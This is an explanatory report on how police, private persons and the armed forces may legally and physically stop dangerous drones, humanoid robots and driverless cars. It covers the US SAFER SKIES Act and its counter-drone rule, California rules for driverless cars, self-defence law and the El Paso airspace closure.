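Police spike strips deflate a car's tyres whether or not a person is driving. The car can still travel some distance on flat tyres, though human drivers often slow down because it becomes hard to handle. Some driverless cars may detect the loss of pressure and pull over, while others could continue on their wheel rims or swerve. Published tests of spike strips against driverless cars are hard to find, so police should keep people well away from the road beyond the strip.

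There is even less evidence about doors. Satyress says that its planned robot ThreeHalves would struggle in narrow doorways, but nobody can test that until the robot works. A humanoid might also be unable to work an ordinary door handle. A promotional video from Unitree shows its H2-X kicking in a car door, which suggests that some humanoids could break a light door, but the video doesn't show how often the robot fails. No official test appears to have measured how long a locked door delays a hostile humanoid.

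Stairs stop most wheeled robots but not legged ones that can climb. Waiting at the bottom for a legged robot to trip is dangerous, because the 35 kg humanoid would release about 1,000 joules if it fell down a flight 3 metres high.

Most directed-energy tests have little bearing on these machines. Defence Equipment & Support says Britain's radio-frequency weapon can engage threats on land and at sea, but the trial results concern airborne drones. Disabling a humanoid or a moving car with a microwave pulse would probably bring the same dangers as suddenly cutting its power. Shooting a humanoid in a shopping centre adds another danger, because people are likely to be behind it.

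The best physical response to that humanoid is often to shut it in the shop. If it cannot reach a charger there, guards can get everyone out, close the door and watch through the glass until its battery runs down.

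## Deciding which public authority may act

In the United States, a police officer can commit a federal crime by stopping a dangerous drone. Federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance made to fly in the air, and in 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board ruled that this covers drones. The statute against sabotaging airliners therefore also protects a 10 kg drone heading for a stadium, and violating it carries up to 20 years in prison. Humanoid robots and driverless cars have no such protection, so police can generally stop them under the powers they already use for traffic and other property.

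### The laws that protect a drone

The laws an officer might break in countering a drone depend on the method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), disabling or seizing a drone may violate federal laws against destroying or seizing aircraft. Jamming, spoofing or hacking may violate laws on communication systems, satellites and computer intrusion. Even detection can be illegal, because equipment that reads the signals between a drone and its pilot may count as a wiretap. Police can use cameras and microphones to detect drones without an exemption, because these do not intercept the drone's communications.

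Radio law is another obstacle. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with licensed or authorised radio communications. *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the section a long-standing barrier to counter-drone work outside the federal government.

Congress made the first exception for law enforcement in 2018, when 6 U.S.C. 124n let the Justice and Homeland Security departments detect, seize and destroy drones that threatened certain protected sites. The armed forces have separate authority. Local police had to rely on federal partners until the SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The SAFER SKIES Act gave similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies, and let the two federal departments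 act more widely to enforce the law and protect the public.

The U.S. Senate's *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), a stand-alone version introduced three days before the signing, exempts trained officers from the laws on aircraft sabotage, aircraft piracy, computer intrusion, satellite interference, wiretapping and the recording of communications data. In that version, the local powers end on 31 December 2031.

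### Who decides, and on what evidence

The details are in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, an interim final rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 while the government was still collecting comments. It allows only officers and employees of a police or prison agency to use the powers. Contractors may maintain the equipment and help with training, but they may not judge the threat or operate a system that interferes with a drone. The stadium's own security company therefore cannot jam the drone under this rule, even if it owns better equipment than the police. Self-defence by private persons is a separate matter.

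Before interfering, officers must determine that there is a credible threat. The test is whether a reasonable person with the operator's training and knowledge would conclude that the drone poses a risk that can be put into words. The rule gives several kinds of evidence:

- intelligence about a planned attack
- flight in restricted airspace, an approach towards a protected place, or failure to respond to warnings
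- an attachment or modification that suggests the drone could cause harm or deliver contraband
- unlawful surveillance of a protected site
- repeated unauthorised flights at the same place

One of these can be enough if it is strong evidence. But repeated flights alone cannot justify interference, because officers must also have current evidence about the particular drone. Officers may not count activity protected by the First Amendment, such as filming a protest, as evidence of a threat.

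The response must also be proportionate. Officers have to use the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the pilot first if they have the equipment and the time. They may not act if falling debris, lost communications or danger to other aircraft would create a greater risk than the drone does.

The certified operator at the controls decides whether to intercept. A police chief may order the operator to hold fire but may not order an interception the operator considers unjustified, and the agency may not punish a good-faith refusal. This suits the stadium, where the drone arrives 50 seconds after detection and the operator has no time to consult anyone. But it also makes the decision depend heavily on one person's reading of a screen. To reduce the risk of a mistake, the rule requires reasonable efforts to confirm that the target is not a known, authorised aircraft. At busy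 sites, one person must work solely on tracking air traffic and reporting what they learn. Someone in that role might have identified the lights that diverted the medical helicopter in New Jersey.

### Training and approved equipment

Officers who only detect drones and warn the pilots can earn a certificate online. Those who interfere with drones need a second certificate and a federal drone pilot's licence. The Congressional Research Service says the course for the second certificate takes two weeks at the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Alabama. An uncertified officer may not operate counter-drone equipment under a certified supervisor's direction. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule bars an officer with only the detection certificate from interfering even in an emergency.

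Two lists limit the equipment police may use, one of approved technology categories and one of approved products. Once the product list includes anything in a category, police must choose from the listed products. Until then, they may use any product in that category, provided the operator has the right certificate and has taken the manufacturer's training. The public cannot easily check the product list because the government keeps it on an FBI portal for law enforcement (FCC, 2026).

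According to MeriTalk's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*, the first categories approved under the rule are expected to be radio detection that intercepts control signals, jamming, and takeover of a drone's control protocol. The expected list excludes nets, guns, lasers and interceptor drones. Using these to damage a drone would normally require the Act's exemption, which covers only approved categories. Local police may therefore have legal authority over a fibre-optic or autonomous drone but no approved way to stop it. The expected list is adequate for an ordinary hobby drone and avoids firing anything over a crowd, but police would still need federal help or a longer list to stop a determined attacker.

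### Thirty days' notice and a fifty-second threat

Police must do most of the coordination long before a drone appears. For a planned operation, they must notify the federal government at least 30 days ahead and submit a signed operations plan at least seven days ahead. The police agency's lawyer, or a prosecutor if it has none, must certify the plan. Police must also coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can restrict flights around the site.

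Police do not need the Justice or Homeland Security departments to approve the notice, so they may proceed if those departments do not reply. If police cannot give 30 days' notice, they must file as early as they can and explain the delay. An ordinary plan lasts up to 30 days, but a plan for a prison, power station or regular sports venue can last up to a year. The legal preparations for a stadium's whole season can therefore be complete before a drone arrives, but the rule is much harder to use for a street party announced three days in advance.

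Once officers switch on a system to interfere with a drone, they have five minutes to tell air traffic control. The stadium drone would have been brought down or reached the stands more than four minutes before that deadline. The notice can warn later flights but may come too late for a helicopter already nearby, which is why the earlier work with the FAA matters.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, police must report to the federal government within 48 hours of interfering with or confiscating a drone. They must delete intercepted communications within 180 days, with exceptions for criminal investigations and lawsuits, and keep a searchable record of their actions for at least six years. Their counter-drone powers are for protection, so police cannot use them solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, though they may keep evidence they come across.

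An agency or officer who knowingly skips the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation or lose the authority to act against drones. A first procedural mistake brings no penalty if the agency reports it and shows that it was trying to comply. Without this exception, an officer with seconds to act might hesitate for fear of making a procedural mistake.

### The FCC's permission to jam, and the phone industry's objection

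The new rule does not exempt police from radio law, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* summarises four steps the agency took on 2 July 2026:

1. It let manufacturers sell and import products on the approved list before these had passed the usual FCC equipment checks.
2. It gave police temporary permission to use the necessary radio frequencies.
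3. It declared that section 333 does not make police liable for jamming under the SAFER SKIES Act.
4. It declared that companies with an experimental licence may test jammers against drones if they control both.

The temporary permission applies nationwide for 180 days. That period, counted from 2 July, ends on 29 December 2026 unless the FCC extends it.

CTIA, the trade association of the US mobile phone industry, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider all four steps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the petitions, CTIA wants the FCC to start with a closely monitored pilot programme, and to make police notify, coordinate with or get approval from affected radio users before jamming. It also wants police operations to follow the "stop buzzer" rules for radio experiments, under which someone must be available to shut off a transmission that causes harm. The FCC invited objections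 to the petitions until 14 September and replies until 29 September.

CTIA's main legal argument is that Congress exempted police from a list of laws and left section 333 off that list. The Senate's text supports this, since every law it sets aside is in the criminal code or the aviation code. The FCC relied on derivative immunity, a doctrine that protects people who carry out work for the government. CTIA replies that the doctrine protects only agents of the federal government, whereas the new rule treats local police as acting independently.

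The FCC's position has some support in 6 U.S.C. 124n, which expressly permits interference with radio communications used to control a drone. Congress probably did not mean to authorise jamming in one statute and leave it illegal under another. But the permission covers only the drone's control signals, not the phone calls of 50,000 spectators. This makes CTIA's practical point stronger than its attempt to overturn the whole arrangement. A duty to warn phone companies before a planned event would be a small burden on police. Protocol takeover also requires a transmission, but it could avoid much of the dispute if it affects only the target drone.

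### One school for more than 18,500 agencies

The training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026), which a US Navy officer wrote in his own name, puts the number of police agencies and prisons that might need trained officers at more than 18,500. The first class graduated in November 2025, so the centre was training roughly eight officers a month. At that rate, training one for each of them would take nearly 200 years. The centre was new and will surely speed up, but each agency or prison would need more than one officer to cover nights, holidays and illness.

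Rohlfing proposes that the FBI train instructors, who would then teach the federal course in state academies. He acknowledges that standards could slip, but points to the national incident-management system, in which states already teach to federal standards. The rule allows the FBI to offer the main course on interfering with drones at other sites, but only through federal training providers. It also allows other qualified providers to offer the shorter course for officers who work only at prisons. A change like the one Rohlfing proposes would have to open the main course to other qualified providers too, while keeping a single authority in charge of certification.

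Agencies can also share trained officers. The rule lets a certified team from one city protect an event in another, while local officers clear people away and look for the pilot. A state could concentrate its teams around stadiums and prisons instead of training someone in every village. Sharing teams works for a scheduled match, but a team two hours away cannot stop a drone that has just appeared over a school.

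The shortage of certified officers was still a concern in the autumn, when 29 governors from both parties asked federal agencies for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Certified officers are scarcer than money for equipment. Rohlfing notes that a $500 million federal grant programme depends on the same certification, so an agency without a trained officer may be unable to use the money.

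### First use by a local force

Police commissioner Jessica Tisch said New York's police department, the NYPD, was the first local force to deploy anti-drone equipment under its own authority, at the US Open tennis tournament in August 2026 (Kost, 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*). The headline is misleading about the method. The equipment, which cost $6.5 million, takes over drones electronically and does not fire at them, as Parascandola (2026) explained in May in *NYPD launches anti-drone defense unit for use at World Cup*.

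The department announced the deployment before play began, so the announcement shows that it was ready to act but not how well it performed. Its teams had already worked under federal authority at the football World Cup that summer. Tisch said more than 100 drones came down at those matches. Parascandola's *NYPD authorized to take out rogue drones flying over the U.S. Open* cites police sources who said most of the drones taken over had belonged to hobbyists.

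The credible-threat test therefore matters in practice. NYPD officials said they would use the technology against anyone who violated the flight restrictions over the tournament, and CBS News' *For U.S. Open, NYPD is authorized to take out drones* describes the authority as covering any unauthorised drone in the area. The rule is narrower than that, because flying in restricted airspace is evidence of a threat, but the operator must still judge whether it is enough in each case. Landing a lost hobbyist's drone gently in an empty car park is much easier to defend as proportionate than jamming it over the stands.

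Federal agencies dealt with far more drones. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at US World Cup venues by 20 June, with a month of the tournament left. FBI director Kash Patel later said the bureau and its local partners had seized more than 700 drones, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The whole country had only a few dozen certified officers, so no local force could have handled that many drones.

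On 9 November 2026, five federal departments, including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone systems. The FAA will assess the risks of proposed systems and can close airspace where it thinks more protection is needed. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that the departments did not publish the text of the agreement. If they follow the process, it should prevent a repeat of the border incident in Texas that February, when officials fired a laser without coordinating with the FAA. As announced, the agreement gives local police no new powers.

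### Driverless cars in California

A California police officer who wants a driverless car to move has to contact the company that runs it, because there may be nobody inside to take the order. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required these companies to staff an emergency phone line at all times. Their cars must also have a two-way voice device so that an officer beside the car can speak to a remote human operator.

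The same law lets emergency officials send a company a message that marks out an area, for example around a fire or a shooting. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. That is quick enough to keep traffic away from fire hoses but far too slow to prevent a collision, since a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.8 km in two minutes.

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. A notice cannot stop a moving car, but several notices about the same fault could lead the department to take the company's cars off the road.

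Police still have their general powers over traffic, so they can close a road, block a car's path or tow it away. If a passenger is on board, constitutional limits on the use of force against people probably also apply. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that police had seized a driver when he crashed into their roadblock, so the way they stopped him had to be reasonable. A passenger who cannot steer or brake has an even stronger claim than a driver to a careful stop.

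### Humanoids and delivery robots

No US law appears to specifically cover how police may stop a humanoid in a public place. Officers would have to use their general powers to protect people from immediate danger, clear an obstruction, investigate a crime and seize property. They can tell the operator to stop the robot and may arrest someone who uses it to commit an assault. In Macau, police needed only general powers like these to lead away the robot that had frightened a pedestrian.

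Virginia passed the first statewide law on small delivery robots in 2017, and many other states have followed. These laws mostly cover matters such as weight, speed and where the robots may travel. Pennsylvania, for instance, classes them as pedestrians. That helps settle who must give way on a pavement, but it does not establish how an officer can stop a robot that fails to respond to people.

American courts have considered a similar problem with dogs, which are legally property but can attack. In *Brown v. Battle Creek Police Department* (2016), a federal appeals court held that shooting a dog during a search is a seizure of property, and that it is reasonable if the dog poses an imminent threat to an officer. A court could apply the same test to a humanoid. Police would then probably be allowed to destroy one that is swinging a knife near shoppers, but not one that is lying still with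 its motors off. Courts may demand more restraint if the robot has a marked emergency stop, since a dog has no such control.

The SAFER SKIES exemptions apply only to unmanned aircraft, so local police still may not jam a humanoid's Wi-Fi or a car's mobile connection. They may use a net, a shield or a locked door against the humanoid in the shopping centre if that is reasonable, whereas for the stadium drone they are likely to have approved radio equipment but no approved net. The ban on jamming the humanoid probably limits police less than it seems to, because a jammer might do little to a robot with onboard autonomy.

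### Police powers over drones in Britain

Britain gives its police more direct powers. Under the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, a constable can order a person to land a drone if the constable has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is controlling it and that it is involved in certain offences. The constable doesn't need training from a national counter-drone school. An order to land will often be the quickest solution if the police can find the pilot.

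The 2021 Act also widened an older police law so that senior officers can authorise interference with a drone or its radio signals to prevent or detect certain offences, if they believe it is necessary and proportionate. Britain's requirement for a senior officer's authorisation makes it easier to hold someone of high rank responsible than in the American system, where the officer at the controls makes the final decision on whether to interfere. But if the authorisation isn't already in place when the drone appears, finding a senior officer uses up part of the same 50 seconds.

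### Who may act against the three example machines

In the table, the humanoid and the drone are in the United States and the car is in California. The table leaves out private persons and the armed forces.

| Machine | Who may order a stop | Who may use force | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a shopping centre | The owner or operator; police may order them to stop it | Police, if reasonable under their general powers | No dedicated rule; in practice the owner and the shopping centre |
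| Driverless car in traffic | The company, often at the request of police; emergency officials may order its cars out of an area | Police, under their general powers and with care for any passenger | The company; the Department of Motor Vehicles after a notice of noncompliance |
| Drone near a full stadium | The pilot can land it; police may warn the pilot | Authorised federal officers, or certified local officers with approved equipment | For local police: federal agencies 30 days ahead, air traffic control within five minutes, and a federal report within 48 hours |

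## What private persons may do to protect themselves

Private persons may use reasonable force to protect themselves and, within narrower limits, their property, but they have none of the special powers that police have against drones. In the United States these rights come mainly from the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, and the details differ between states. Each right is a privilege, meaning a defence to a claim that would otherwise succeed. If a robot's owner sues someone for breaking it, that person has to show that the circumstances justified the damage. The test depends on whether the robot was attacking a person, damaging or entering property, or apparently spying.

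### A robot that attacks a person

People may use force in self-defence if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and their response is proportionate to the threat. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) applies these two tests to robots on the ground. A belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, because courts consider how the situation looked to the person at the time. Harm is imminent if it has begun or is about to begin. A shopper may therefore hit a humanoid robot that is swinging at her, but not one that swung at her yesterday and is now switched off.

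Proportionality allows much more force against a robot than against a human attacker. A person normally can't use deadly force in response to a punch, but a robot is property, so even a modest threat of injury can justify destroying it. The robot's price matters little when someone is at risk of injury. The privilege also covers a bystander who protects someone else.

Courts have little experience of judging when fear of a robot is reasonable. Zhu and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a lone walker at night, quietly and at a constant distance, then speeds up to overtake. Its designers meant this to be considerate, but the walker may think something is stalking her. Shared habits help prevent such mistakes between people. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man who had kicked another regained his right to self-defence by stepping back, because people generally understand this as withdrawing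 from a fight. Robots have no equivalent signal. If a legged robot bumps into someone and sits down because that is its safe state, the person may find the movement more alarming than the bump.

For this reason, the three researchers argue that courts should accept a claim of self-defence more readily against a robot than against a human. No court appears to have adopted this rule. Under such a rule, the woman in Macau could probably have justified pushing away the G1 she found behind her, but not going after it once the police had led it away.

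### A robot that damages or enters property

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law on civil wrongs. *Man arrested for shooting down a neighbor's drone*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the relevant rule. People may damage someone else's movable property if they reasonably believe this is necessary to protect their own land or belongings, and if the damage is not unreasonable compared with the harm they fear. Under a related rule on human trespassers, the landowner should first ask them to leave, unless asking would be useless or too slow. With a robot, the equivalent would be speaking to the operator or pressing the stop button.

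The price of the machine matters much more here than in self-defence. The legal scholars Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, examine how far people may go against robots that trespass or seem to spy. They had summarised an earlier draft in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*, which describes the property test as largely a comparison of costs. If *p* is the probability that the robot will do the damage, *L* the value of that damage and *V* the value of the robot, breaking it is reasonable only if, roughly,

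*pL* > *V*

Any danger that force would pose to other people also counts against using it. Suppose a robot worth $10,000 is rolling towards laboratory equipment worth $300,000. If it has a 5% chance of wrecking the equipment, the expected loss is $15,000, which could justify breaking the robot if nothing gentler would work. At 1%, the expected loss is $3,000, less than the robot is worth. Courts would not expect anyone to make this calculation in an emergency, and they allow for hasty decisions and poor information.

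A defender usually has to guess what the robot is worth. In an interview with GE, Froomkin said that the fancier a drone looks, the less right people have to damage it. He and Colangelo worry that this would reward makers for making cheap robots look expensive.

A drone's mere presence overhead is a poor reason to damage it. Flying over someone's land is a trespass only if the aircraft enters the airspace immediately above the ground and substantially interferes with the owner's use of the land. Even then, Froomkin and Colangelo argue, trespass alone never justifies shooting the drone, because the drone is worth more than the small damages for such a trespass. In a town, they would accept shooting only to protect a person or perhaps a uniquely valuable object. Landowners in sparsely populated areas have more freedom, since a stray shot is less likely to hit anyone.

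### Joe v. McBay and Boggs v. Merideth

In *Joe v. McBay*, McBay had his son shoot down a neighbour's six-rotor drone with a shotgun in rural California. The neighbours disagreed about whose land the drone had been over, but the small claims court in Stanislaus County ruled that McBay had acted unreasonably either way. Froomkin (2015) argues in *Drone Shooting in the News* that the location matters. He thinks McBay should pay if the drone was not over his land, but if it was trespassing, whether he should pay depends on what it seemed to be doing and whether the shot or the crash endangered anyone. A small claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, so the decision gives only a hint of how they would treat a similar shooting.

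*Boggs v. Merideth* might have clarified whether landowners may shoot at drones over their property, but a federal court dismissed the case. William Merideth shot down David Boggs's drone with a shotgun in Kentucky in 2015. Merideth said the drone was trespassing and invading his family's privacy, according to the law firm Benesch's *Lawsuit Against "Drone Slayer" Dismissed* (2017). Boggs said it was about 200 feet (60 metres) up and was not recording the property, Unmanned Aerial reports. He sought $1,500 in damages and a declaration that landowners may not shoot at drones flying as his had.

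The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed *Boggs v. Merideth* in March 2017 without deciding who was right. The judge treated the claim for the broken drone as an ordinary state-law dispute that did not belong in federal court. He added that proving the drone was over Merideth's land would not have settled the matter, because a state court would still have had to decide whether Merideth reasonably believed he needed to protect his property and whether the damage he did was reasonable.

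### A robot that seems to be spying

It is doubtful whether anyone may use force just to protect their privacy. Zhu and colleagues note that American common law has not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence. The Restatement's rule on property covers the protection of land and belongings, which a camera does not harm.

Froomkin and Colangelo want a broad right to act against spying robots. By the time a victim could get a court order, the drone would be gone, and a recording of someone undressing can do lasting harm that money barely repairs. The victim also can't know what the robot has captured or what its operator will do with it. They argue that because nobody can reliably estimate the victim's loss, *L*, courts should give the victim the benefit of the doubt when the risk to others is small. They are more cautious about a drone that stays outside the property line,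 since its operator may have a free-speech right to take at least some photographs.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, takes a stricter view of the existing law. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he says that people would probably need to face a threat to a person, or maybe to property, before they could destroy a drone without risking a claim from its owner. Froomkin, in *Drone Debate*, would require the occupant's consent for drones to fly over private land, whereas Calo would allow the flights because he wants to encourage innovation.

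Calo's position is safer for anyone deciding what to do today. Force may also fail to protect privacy, because a drone that streams live video has already sent footage by the time someone brings it down. Closing the curtains and reporting the operator to the police does not endanger the neighbours.

### How uncertainty makes mistakes reasonable

Froomkin and Colangelo's main argument is that a bystander can rarely tell whether an unfamiliar robot is armed, has a camera or is strong enough to break a bone. The law judges people by what they could reasonably believe, so the less they can know about a robot, the more often a court will excuse a mistake. People could therefore break many harmless robots and leave the owners with no claim.

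In the laboratory example, if 1 in 20 unmarked robots of that kind is dangerous, a guard who can't tell them apart faces a 5% risk from each. The comparison of costs would then justify breaking all 20, including the 19 harmless ones. If reliable markings let the guard recognise most of the harmless robots, the guard would not break those by mistake.

Froomkin and Colangelo therefore propose ways of reducing the uncertainty:

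- **No armed robots.** A complete ban in the United States would remove one of the strongest reasons for fearing an unknown machine.
- **Visible markings and lights.** These would warn of a robot's presence and show what it can do, such as film or record sound.
- **Identification of owners.** Each robot would have a number in a public registry, as cars do, and drones would also carry a radio tag that people could read from a distance.

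Under such a system, a robot that carried a declaration of harmlessness would have a legal presumption in its favour, and anyone who attacked it would have to justify doing so. False declarations would undermine this protection for everyone, so Froomkin and Colangelo would punish them as fraud or worse. Remote ID already provides some of this information for drones in the United States, but not whether they have a camera. Markings also describe a robot as its maker built it, so a humanoid correctly marked as unarmed could still pick up a knife after being hijacked.

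A broad right to self-help would put other people at risk. In August 2026, someone in Alabama shot down a drone that Michael Gardner was using to photograph a house for a client. In PetaPixel's *Real Estate Photographer's Drone Blasted Out of the Sky* (2026), he warns that a punctured battery could catch fire and burn down the house it lands on. He has an obvious interest in discouraging people from shooting at drones, but the FAA also calls doing so a significant safety hazard. People misjudge their targets too, as they did during the New Jersey drone scare. Froomkin and Colangelo accept that the existing rules may make some people too willing to attack, which is why they emphasize markings.

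### A federal crime even where property law excuses the act

Someone who shoots down a drone can have a good defence if the owner sues and still go to prison. Property law settles only whether the shooter owes the owner money. The federal law against aircraft sabotage also protects drones, and it has no exception for landowners. New Jersey's criminal code excuses property damage that would be privileged in a civil case, but a state can't excuse a federal crime. A federal court might accept self-defence from someone who knocked down a drone flying at their face, but it would be much less likely to accept trespass or privacy as a defence.

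Justin Kress of Florida was sentenced in 2026 to 15 months in federal prison and ordered to pay $8,200 for attempting to destroy an aircraft, a police drone he had shot at. Green's *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone* reports that sheriff's deputies were using the drone in March 2025 to watch him on his own rural land while they tried to arrest him. The case confirms that owning the land below a drone gives no immunity for shooting at it. But it is a poor test of self-defence or privacy, because Kress had told neighbours he would shoot at officers who came for him, and his guilty plea meant no court had to rule on a defence.

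Prosecutors can bring other charges. Wendell Goney, another Florida man, shot down a police drone in 2021 and was sentenced to four years for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, according to Reason's *Florida Man Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison*. In June 2026, Florida police arrested a man who had allegedly fired a BB rifle at a drone they were using to look for a bear. Digital Camera World's *As a photographer, even I find drones annoying* reports that he faces up to 15 years under state law. The FAA can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal case.

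### State bills of 2025 and 2026

Some state politicians have tried to give landowners a clearer right to act. The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 1422* (2025) would have let certain people use reasonable force to stop a drone from conducting surveillance. DroneXL (2025) reports that it applied to drones below 500 feet (about 150 metres). Most drones may fly no higher than 400 feet, so the bill would have covered nearly every ordinary flight. The Senate set it aside in April 2025 when a companion bill passed. According to the Florida Senate, the companion bill makes it a crime to use a drone to record people on private property in violation of their reasonable expectation of privacy. This gives victims a stronger reason to call the police.

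The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Civilian Enforced No-Fly Zone Act* (2025) would have gone further by letting occupants destroy any drone flying below 400 feet over their property without permission, even one that was doing no harm. It offered them immunity from civil and criminal liability unless they intentionally hurt someone or damaged property in the process. As worded, the immunity might have protected a careless shooter whose pellets hit a neighbour, but it could not have prevented a federal prosecution.

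No state law of 2025 or 2026 appears to give private persons a general right to shoot down drones. Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026) reports that 23 states had enacted new drone laws that year by June, but states are increasingly giving the power to take drones down to trained police. Louisiana gave its officers this power in 2025, and Arizona protects officers from liability when they disable drones suspected of serving organised crime near the Mexican border. The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), a pending bill introduced in February, would forbid private operators to put weapons on drones, a rule similar to Froomkin and Colangelo's ban on armed robots.

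### The humanoid in the corridor

Suppose the 35 kg humanoid in the shopping centre stands still and blocks a corridor. It threatens no physical harm, and the shopper who wants to get past doesn't own the corridor, so she can't justify breaking the robot as self-defence or defence of property. She can ask its operator to move it, press its stop button or go another way. A gentle push that does no damage is unlikely to lead to a claim, but a hard shove could topple the robot onto a child. If the corridor is filling with smoke and the robot blocks the only exit, her life is at risk and she may knock it over or break it to get out.

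Suppose the robot grips her arm. The harm has begun, so she may hit the robot or break its fingers, and passers-by may help her. If the stop button is within reach, pressing it may be the quickest way to free her, but on some robots the brakes would lock the hand around her arm and someone would have to force it open. She would have a defence even if the robot's records later showed that it had only tried to steady her, as long as her fear was reasonable. Once it has let go and moved away, she may not chase and smash it.

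A robot has no life to lose and no legal rights, so nobody has to weigh its survival against the defender's injury, as a court would weigh a human attacker's. Froomkin and Colangelo would reconsider this if robots became conscious, which they think is far off. A bullet that goes through the robot can still kill the person behind it, and breaking a driverless car's controls can injure its passenger. A defence against the robot's owner does not automatically excuse harm to anyone else. Hitting the operator falls under the stricter rules for force against people. The owner can still claim for unreasonable damage. If the shopper in the first example wrecked the robot out of impatience, she could owe its full value, which is at least $13,500 for a new G1.

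## Using the armed forces at home and across borders

Armed forces own most of the weapons that can stop a large or fast robot, but the law seldom lets them use those weapons at home. A cross-border strike on a robot or on whoever sent it can start a conflict between states.

### American limits on troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the US armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly permits it. The ban does not apply to the Coast Guard, or to the National Guard while it serves under a state governor. Troops may also repel an attack on the country and protect their own bases, because these count as military tasks.

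The same drone can therefore be a police matter if a hobbyist is flying it over a stadium, or a military one if a foreign army sent it. Someone with 50 seconds to watch a 10 kg drone approach is unlikely to know who sent it.

In 2016 Congress gave the military power to act against drones at certain places, whoever is flying them. Under 10 U.S.C. 130i, the Secretary of Defense may authorise military personnel to track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, take it over or destroy it, even where federal aircraft piracy laws or the federal criminal code would otherwise forbid this. The drone must threaten a facility or asset that the Secretary has designated. At first, these facilities and assets had to serve nuclear deterrence, missile defence or military space missions. A year later Congress added other categories, including air defence, special operations, large test ranges and help with protecting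 the president, and it has amended the section since.

A football stadium has no such mission, so soldiers nearby with the right weapon would normally have to leave the drone to the police. The section does not cover humanoids or driverless cars either. Guards can stop a driverless car at the gate of a base because commanders may protect their bases, but the police must deal with it on the road outside.

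Other laws also let the military help the police indirectly by lending equipment, training officers and sharing information, provided that troops take no direct part in searches, seizures or arrests. Pentagon policy allows a local commander to answer a civil authority's request for help when lives are at stake and there is no time to seek approval from Washington. This policy would let troops carry the wounded out of the stands, but not arrest the pilot.

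### The El Paso airspace closure

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) traces the closure to a dispute between agencies over the laser that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had fired near Fort Bliss days earlier, possibly at a balloon. An official told NPR (2026) that the Pentagon had allowed CBP, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to fire at what it believed was a Mexican drug cartel's drone.

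Other accounts conflict with this one. The Trump administration said cartel drones had entered US airspace. Lee and Boak (2026), in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*, attributed the closure to the Pentagon's plans to test a laser, while a later report in the Texas Tribune (2026) said CBP had already used one. Aerospace News dates the laser's deployment to 11 February, after the closure had begun. It is more plausible that the shot came first, because that would explain why the FAA acted so suddenly, and officials told both NPR and ABC that this was the order of events. But most of the officials were anonymous, and the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

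The arrangement probably complied with the Posse Comitatus Act. According to Aerospace News, the Pentagon lent the 20-kilowatt laser, and CBP staff operated it after training from a military task force. Congress permits that kind of help, and CBP's department has its own powers against drones. But the laws giving the two departments these powers also require them to coordinate with the FAA when their work might affect air safety. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but according to DW's sources, the army went ahead without FAA approval.

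The Pentagon could lend the laser, CBP could fire it and the FAA could close the airspace, and no agency could quickly prevent or reverse the others' actions. If the FAA did not know how dangerous the beam was and could not stop anyone from firing it, keeping aircraft away was the main protection it had left, even though a ten-day closure looks extreme.

The agencies had some warning that coordination would be difficult. RAND's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones* (2025) describes a March 2025 exercise in which more than 100 people from over two dozen federal agencies worked through imaginary drone incursions. The scenarios drew on two bases, including Fort Bliss. The exercise did not prevent the confusion 11 months later. When the military then shot down one of CBP's drones, the FAA closed the airspace over Fort Hancock, Texas, according to an encyclopaedia article, *2026 Texas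 and New Mexico airspace closures*.

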